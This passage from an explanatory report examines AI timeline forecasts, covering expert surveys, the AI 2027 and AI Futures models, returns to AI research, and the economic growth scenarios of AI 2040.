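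Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, raised the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences. Suppose a panellist sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, 20 percent. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

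So this panellist should answer 36 percent. Under the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answered 23 percent would see only about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalised the square of the error, so the best answer was the weighted average above. If it had penalised the size of the error itself, the best answer would have been 20 percent, the share expected in the likelier case.

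Few people do this calculation in the middle of a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question as asking for his own probability, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell what the 23 percent measures. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking panellists to predict the panel's answers, because a question that events never settle cannot otherwise be scored or rewarded. That defence is fair, and titotal's proposed remedy allows for it by asking panellists first for their own probability, unscored, and then for what the panel will say. Titotal also accepted that the mistake does not affect most of the report's other findings.

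The 2026 question about AGI largely avoids this problem because it asks for an actual probability, the chance that a majority of the panel will agree. That chance still depends on both whether AGI arrives and whether the panel recognises it. The panel's membership will also change almost completely over 75 years. The institute has promised to recruit a similar panel for one of its 2030 questions if this one no longer exists, but nobody can say who would count as similar in 2090.

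### All tasks or all occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey of AI researchers, shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. In 2023, the median forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median year was 2116.

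An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy, but Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that people think of a whole surgeon or teacher, with all the judgement the job involves, when they read "occupation", but of something small and separable when they read "task".

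Both dates moved a long way in one year, from 2060 and 2164 in the previous survey, in 2022. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the newer survey the most recent large survey of experts. They add that the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Answers about risk also varied with the wording, with between 38 and 51 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

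AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date, 2047 for tasks, has circulated far more widely than the later one for occupations, and suggests combining the two. A combined date would be less misleading than 2047 alone, but an average of two inconsistent answers is hard to interpret, so it seems better to quote both dates.

Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, even for a version of the question that requires skill with robots. Metaculus settles these questions with a list of specific tests, and a system could pass them all while still falling short of the best professionals in some occupations. Part of the 20-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP therefore comes from their different definitions. The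 rest is probably real disagreement. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, so they may be people who already expect rapid progress.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would do this by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30. The median for 2030 was about 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

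AI did it twice within about a year. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort took roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

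The panel's question may still resolve as "No" for 2027, and perhaps even for 2030, because it depends on the Clay Institute. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable outlet and also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. For the one problem solved earlier, the process took seven years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, noticed the rule and gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Some panellists may have kept their 2030 figure low for the same reason, which would make it a weaker measure of their view of AI than it appears.

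Forecasters on Metaculus were also cautious. In late 2025, 230 of them gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, in response to a question posed by isinlor (2020).

The second early test concerns METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, this time with 80 percent reliability. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred with more than seven months left.

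Both results, and an earlier one, suggest that the panel expects too little of AI in mathematics and programming. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best model would score 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 did so by solving a handful of problems from a small and changing set, so the result is weaker than it sounds, but the error is in the same direction as the tournament's underestimates of AI.

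One way to measure how much this should change anyone's view of the panel is to compare the probabilities that different people gave to what happened. If the 2030 question is read as asking about the mathematics alone, Mayland gave 40 percent and the median expert 20, so the proofs were twice as likely on his view. That is a modest reason to trust him somewhat more, and an event with a 20 percent chance does happen one time in five. Like the tournament's surprises, these results are related, since they all come from rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

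Early results are also a biased sample, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if it has happened by then. If the panel expects too much of AI in medicine or robotics, nobody can show it until the deadlines pass. Questions that resolve early will therefore tend to make forecasters look too cautious, even if they are well calibrated overall.

Progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about the later parts of the panel's AGI forecast, which depends on the non-physical occupation where AI progresses slowest and on what the system costs to run. A panellist who had expected the proofs could still reasonably answer 2050. But the panel gave that answer in April and May 2026, before either proof, and its next answer to the same question will show how much the experts think mathematics matters.

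## How do scenarios set the speed of AI progress?

Forecasters set the pace of an AI scenario in three main ways. Some extend a measured trend, such as the growth of compute. Others estimate how much compute human-level AI would need and when a company will have that much. The most ambitious forecasts also model how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This feedback largely determines what a scenario looks like in the 2030s, and it is very hard to measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

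### Extending trends in compute and task length

The simplest method is to assume that a trend continues. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) examined bottlenecks in chip supply and estimated that the world's AI compute would grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. A compute trend doesn't show what AI will be able to do with the hardware, so forecasters usually combine it with a trend in capability. Many use METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

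To turn task length into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate a programmer's job. In the AI Futures Project's account of its December 2025 model, Kokotajlo wonders whether the required length is a month or 100 years. Leading models managed 12-hour tasks in February 2026. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in mid-2027 and 100 working years in late 2030. If it doubles every eight months, the dates are August 2028 and mid-2035.

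The forecast date also depends on the shape of the curve. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite task length, which a steady exponential never reaches. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore prefer a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. When Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential instead, his model's date for the automation of coding became five years later, 2034, or 2030 if he assumed the faster doubling of recent years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that its model's date could fall anywhere from 2028 to 2049, depending on how sharply the curve is set to steepen.

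Revenue is a cruder guide. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's current output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which makes a thirty-year extrapolation of task length indefensible.

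### Comparing AI with the brain

Before forecasters had good data on trends in AI capability, they based their predictions on the brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s.

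Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, an estimate of what all nervous systems have performed over the history of evolution. She weighted these possibilities, projected how spending, hardware prices and algorithms would change, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

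Because Cotra's estimates span 17 powers of ten, her forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as her lowest estimate without producing human-level AI, so at least that estimate was too low for the methods of the time. Later forecasting models kept her idea of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the operations, its effective compute doubles without any new chips.

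### Modelling the feedback from AI to AI research

Cotra's model left out the help that AI might give to AI researchers. Tom Davidson added it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed that AI could take over more of them as effective compute rose. Each newly automated task speeds up research, which raises effective compute and allows AI to take over the next task. In his median case, AI went from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them in about three years.

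Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

A simplified equation shows why small differences in the feedback matter so much. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let C be the total research effort so far. More past research means better AI, which does more research each year:

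dC/dt = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Under this equation, each doubling of C takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
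|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |

With r = 1.2, the doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on. Their total length approaches 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, so the equation gives unlimited growth by then. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so some constraint missing from the equation must slow growth before that point. With r = 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A scenario writer who picks 1.2 instead of 0.8 gets a thousandfold increase more than fourteen years sooner.

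### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027* came with a timeline model that forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model.

One of titotal's main objections was to the superexponential curve, the version of the model in which each doubling of task length took 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the curve reaches infinity in under four years, whatever task length it starts from. On a steady exponential with the same doubling time, an AI that could manage only one-millisecond tasks would be more than seven years behind one that could manage 15-minute tasks. On the superexponential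 curve, both would reach infinity on the same day. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI is today.

In the critique, titotal also found that the model fitted past data poorly when run backwards, and that a widely shared graph did not show the curve the code produced. More generally, titotal argued that a complicated model based on little data can make guesses look better supported than they are.

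Lifland, replying for the forecasters, accepted and corrected several of the errors but defended the use of a superexponential curve. The AI Futures Project still defends it by arguing that if AI will one day outperform humans at tasks of every length, the length of the tasks it can complete must reach infinity at some finite date. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it does not show that the steepening has begun or how sharp it will be.

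The forecasters then replaced the whole model in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years were added because AI speeds up progress less in the new model before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and the need for compute to run experiments added about another. Revised estimates of other settings accounted for the rest.

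The old dates depended on weak assumptions, as titotal argued. They look better now than they did in December 2025 because the newest forecasts are close to them again, but a faulty model can give a nearly correct date by luck.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The new version, the AI Futures Model, uses the leading company's compute, the size of its research staff and some measure of how capable AI already is. It has 33 adjustable settings. Some are based on data, but many are informed guesses, so the forecasters run the model many times with different values and report the spread of results.

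The model repeats the following calculation as time passes:

1. Effective compute equals training compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Human and AI work on those tasks combine into a total amount of coding labour, and the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.
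4. Research effort equals the number of experiments multiplied by *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
5. Software efficiency grows with research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The higher efficiency then feeds back into the first step.

The model gives dates for several milestones, the last of which is superintelligence. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* also matches the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

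Research taste matters increasingly after coding is automated. A company with unlimited free programmers still has to wait for experiments to run, so it gains most by choosing better ones. Research taste is also the least certain part of the model, because nobody has seen how it develops in AI beyond the human level. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the arrival of automated coding.

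### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates, after each adjusted the model's results for factors it leaves out. The superhuman coder milestone used in 2025 was stricter than the Automated Coder.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
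| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Much of the movement came early in 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added alternatives to task length. These were revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift. Their simple uplift forecast assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

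The starting value is the weak point. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because the programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of about 4 in an April survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029. A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that even a very large speedup for human programmers does not show that AI could work without them.

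Kokotajlo took some comfort in getting similar dates from task length, uplift and revenue. The three estimates are not fully independent, though, since the same person chose the settings for all of them and the same model produced the dates. The forecasts also remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80 percent range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and his co-author Brendan Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050.

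New evidence arrived in November from a METR team that had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

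Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by that month. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, though adding an estimate of the smaller speedup in May made the date later. Using simpler extrapolations, they got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

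These dates deserve some caution. When a model gives an observation a 4 percent chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong, and the few simulations that match the observation may do so for the wrong reasons. Several of the simpler methods also rely on recent figures from Anthropic, so errors in those figures could affect all of them. If the true speedup is nearer 1.4 than 2, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

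Another key factor is how well AI learns to judge research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which small experiments will work at full scale, and the other is knowing whether a better test score means a better system in real use. A company can test the first quickly but not the second. In this variant, AI that beats the top experts arrives in June 2027 if both improve quickly, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that speed.

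Other forecasters have also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that many sceptics remain.

All these dates are conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove its forecasts wrong.

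### How large are the returns to research?

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress in the simple equation. *AI 2027*'s takeoff model used 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their study of takeoff driven by software alone.

The AI Futures Project now reports a related quantity, b, the length of each doubling of AI's contribution to research compared with the one before. It converts between the two with this formula:

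b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The result differs slightly from the earlier ratio because it concerns doublings of AI's contribution rather than of total effort. The values in *AI 2027* correspond to a b of 0.64 to 0.78. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improved, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. But the doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent b was below 0.7, which requires an r above 2.

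Researchers cannot directly measure r for a world in which AI does all the research. They can compare past gains in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, but both are hard to measure, and humans did nearly all of that research. The AI Futures Project instead looks at how quickly AI has moved from the level of weak human performers to that of strong ones on various tests, and assumes that AI's research taste will improve similarly.

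We cannot infer r from the acceleration at Anthropic, because research speeds up for a while at any value of r when AI takes over a growing share of the work. After that, the pace depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far. That is some evidence for a higher r, but a year of data from one company cannot show what will happen after a thousandfold improvement.

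A scenario can include enormous change without an r above 1. METR's simpler model has eight settings and deliberately cautious assumptions. In this model, AI never automates all of AI research, and human work on the remaining tasks limits the pace. If AI handles a share f of the tasks almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), so automating half the work doubles the speed and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. The median simulation reaches 99 percent in 2032. In most simulations, software efficiency has risen at least a thousandfold by 2035, even though its growth never becomes explosive.

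The model took about 15 hours to build, and its settings are educated guesses. It cannot be tested against earlier years because AI automated very little research before 2025. Even so, its results suggest that a scenario writer who doubts the intelligence explosion still has to explain why the early 2030s would be ordinary.

### What could slow progress over a decade

Chips and energy set the most obvious limits. A company can buy a larger share of the world's chips for a few years, but eventually growth depends on new factories and power stations, which take years to build. In METR's simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. It therefore grows roughly 2,000-fold over the ten years from 2026, compared with 14,000-fold if the early rate continued. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, however, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes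 from software, so slower hardware growth delays the scenario less than these figures suggest.

Software research also needs hardware to test ideas, so ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips cannot run ten times as many large experiments. Lifland thinks companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute, which would weaken this limit without removing it.

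Some steps take time no matter how much labour is available. A better algorithm helps only once a company has trained a new model with it. The AI Futures Model left out that training time until August 2026, and including it made takeoff somewhat slower. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead suspects the model still omits similar delays, so for a quarter of the simulations he sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats the top experts.

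Physical experiments are even slower. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes judging takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring in technologies such as batteries, materials and robots if AI did all the intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't very worried about it expect the physical world to change slowly. They may share the AI Futures Project's expectations for 2028 but have completely different ones for 2035.

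Diminishing returns matter more over a decade than over a year. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, and progress would then slow well before it reached any physical limit. Over the same period, AI could design better chips and help build factories and power stations. The AI Futures Model leaves this out, which its developers think makes it overestimate the chance of takeoffs lasting more than a few years.

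### Takeoff in *AI 2040*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the original forecast for *AI 2027*, gave a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide margins of error and assuming no increase in training compute. In *AI 2040*, the last part of that period, from AI that beats the top human experts to superintelligence, takes only about two months on the default path, which has no international deal.

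Nobody can build a chip factory in two months, so nearly all of that final improvement would have to come from better software running on existing hardware. The two-month estimate therefore depends on high returns to research at the stage for which there is the least evidence. A few of the delays described above would be enough to turn two months into six or twelve.

The deal stretches those two months to about five years, from the pause in the mid-2030s to 2040. Governments can slow progress by controlling compute because companies need compute both to run experiments and to train each new model. The AI Futures Project first added training time to its model of AI progress while researching this scenario. The change also lets the group estimate how much a given cut in compute would slow progress.

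The deal looks more valuable if AI progress is fast by default. If AI took five years to get from expert level to superintelligence without a deal, governments could react to problems as they appeared, and they would gain less from agreeing in advance. If it took only two months, they would have to decide almost everything beforehand. A reader who thinks two months is too short an estimate can still favour the plan, but has less reason to treat it as urgent.

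### Why saturated benchmarks weaken long extrapolations

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems for AI. It *saturates* when the best models solve nearly all of them, and its scores can then no longer measure how much better a new model is. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that two years of data justify extending a trend for about two more years, but a scenario that runs to 2040 has to extend it for fourteen.

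Forecasters can join several benchmarks into one longer series. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by placing models on a common scale, so harder tests can track progress once models near the top score on easier ones. The AI Futures Project put the leading model at 161 points in August 2026, with the index rising about 15 points a year. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests. Someone extending the trend to 300 points would have to guess whether such a system could run a laboratory or only pass difficult exams. Most of the tests also have answers that are easy to check, so the index could rise steadily while AI's judgement on messier work lagged behind.

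Task length can still saturate as a measure in practice, even though tasks can always get longer, because METR has to construct the tasks and pay skilled people to complete them to learn how long they take. A test of month-long tasks needs people who will work on each for a month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

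In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring task length by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady exponential growth from a curve heading towards infinity, in the year they most needed to know.

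## How do scenarios work out the effects on growth, jobs and human influence?

Forecasters who agree on what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about its effect on the economy. In *AI 2040*, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Economists who imagined AI surpassing humans at most tasks by 2030 expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5 percent a year in 2050. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how fully machines can replace workers and how quickly companies would adopt them.

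### How automation could speed up growth

Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because people have to operate them. In a common textbook formula, an economy that doubles its machines without adding workers produces only about a quarter more. If AI systems and robots can do the workers' jobs, a company can buy labour as well as equipment, and doubling both doubles output. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips and robots. The human workforce doesn't expand this way because each worker takes about twenty years to grow up.

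If machines do all the work, the growth rate is roughly:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out each year

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that reinvests 25 percent of its output. If each dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually, the economy grows by about 3 percent a year. Those figures are fairly ordinary for a rich country, so full automation is not enough for very fast growth. Much also depends on the price of a robot relative to the value of what it makes. If a robot could produce goods worth its own price within a year, an economy that reinvested half its output and lost 10 percent of its robots annually would grow by 40 percent a year.

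New ideas could add a further loop. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy), describes how this loop worked for most of history. Better ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke after about 1880, when people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI can do research, more output can again pay for more researchers. However, estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough, so a good fit to that history is only weak evidence for this explanation of growth.

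### The tasks that AI cannot do

Both loops slow down if some essential work still needs people. If making anything takes 100 tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can do 90 of them for almost nothing, everyone moves to the remaining ten and output can rise tenfold but no further. That is 12 percent growth a year if spread over 20 years, and less than 5 percent over 50. Falling prices strengthen the effect. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on everything else, so further progress in the automated part of the economy adds less and less to total output.

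The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens if compute can do all economically valuable work, so that no such tasks remain. He calls work *bottleneck work* if growth cannot continue without it, and *supplementary work* otherwise. In his analysis, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, perhaps live theatre, but this does not limit growth, and output grows with the supply of compute.

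Wages then settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. In a simplified version, suppose that L people have jobs and that the available compute can do the work of M more. Labour's share of income is

L / (M + L)

Workers receive half of all income when M equals L, and 1 percent when M is 99 times L. Their share can fall this far without their wages falling, because nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

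Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that this bottleneck would not last, because an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Doing every remote job requires spatial reasoning and real-time control, and language models today run robot arms and fly drones. This is a good reason to expect capable robot software soon after AGI, but someone still has to build the robots, and the growth formula shows how much their cost affects growth.

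### The GATE model

Epoch AI combined these mechanisms in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, whose forecast of AGI in 2034 came up earlier. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the model joins a compute-based account of AI development to an account of automation and a model of economic growth. In words, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute.
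2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks.
3. People, AI and physical capital together produce output. Research also improves technology, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. The economy consumes part of its output and invests the rest. Investing very quickly costs extra, because factories and data centres are expensive to build in a hurry.

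The investment in the fourth step is an input to the first. Users can change the main assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires, how easily one kind of work can substitute for another, and how fast research gets harder.

With its default settings, the GATE model predicts that 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, will immediately go into AI development. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* cites this as an example of an unrealistic prediction and advises readers to treat the results as qualitative. It attributes part of the problem to the assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task, when in practice it would often need robots or other equipment.

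Epoch AI later tested whether more realistic obstacles would prevent explosive growth. In its model, it made investors uncertain about AI, made it harder for workers to change jobs, and included *externalities*, the benefits of AI development that go to people other than the investor. Externalities give investors less reason to pay for AI development. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the three obstacles together slowed growth, but it still became explosive around full automation. Even with 40 percent of tasks automated, the simulated world economy grew by 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak in the twentieth century.

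The model's 12 percent figure is more informative than its growth explosion. Very fast growth follows almost directly from assuming that machines can do every task and build more machines, so the explosion is not evidence that machines will be able to do every task. The model does suggest that someone who expects AI to do 40 percent of the work needs a specific reason to expect ordinary growth. The reason might be that a few of the remaining tasks are much harder to do without than the model assumes.

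### Growth, jobs and the dividend in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* forecasts 50 percent growth in 2032, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Rodriguez and Cox give about 85 percent by 2032–33, with a limit of one doubling a year. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, once an obvious slip in the wording is corrected. That is an average of about 70 percent a year. According to the footnote, output would grow even more without the limits that governments negotiate on AI and robots.

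Human labour quickly becomes unimportant in such an economy, so just 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 and a citizen's dividend replaces wages. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, explains that governments limit how much compute and how many robots companies may deploy, auction permits for that capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would bid a lot for the right to run machines this productive, so much of the profit would go to the public.

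According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold rise in two years. An economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time, so the rest of the rise has to come from a growing share of output going to the dividend, or from how the scenario measures money when most prices are collapsing. The scenario links the dividend to compute because compute production rises quickly while the prices of most other goods fall. A household with $1.6 million in 2035 would be very rich by present standards, but the exact amount means little.

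The figures depend on a few large assumptions. Andy Masley, who reviewed a draft, lists extremely rapid AI progress, AI that readily substitutes for human inputs, and good government around the world. He has no firm view on any of these assumptions, but once he granted them, he found it surprisingly hard to find flaws in the conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Masley's comments in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the economic projections too optimistic but not crazy. The Windfall Trust reports that other critics dispute how much automated research would yield and how quickly AI would spread.

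Mowshowitz also thinks the plan would survive much weaker growth. That seems right for the agreement between governments, whose main purpose is to make superintelligence safer, but it is less clear for the dividend. If growth stayed low because AI could not replace many workers, few people would need the money. But AI could also take many jobs while output grew slowly, and then a large part of the population would need support from an economy not much richer than today's.

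### Why growth becomes a security question

A small advantage in growth matters more when growth is fast. After T years, the ratio between two economies that started at the same size is

((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))^T

where g₁ and g₂ are their growth rates. Scott Alexander's ninefold gap between the American and Chinese economies comes from growth of 150 and 100 percent a year, since (2.5 / 2)¹⁰ is about 9.3. At 3.5 and 2.5 percent, the faster economy would be only 10 percent larger after ten years.

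An economy nine times the size of its rival's can easily build far more weapons, data centres and robots. The slower-growing country would foresee this and might act before it fell too far behind. In the scenario, governments therefore agree not only to limit compute, which is the core of their deal, but also to confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor.

A shared speed limit would not be enough. If one country grew at the limit of one doubling a year and the other grew 60 percent a year, the ratio between them after ten years would again be 9.3. The slower country would also need a way to keep up or a reason to trust the faster one.

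### What economists expect

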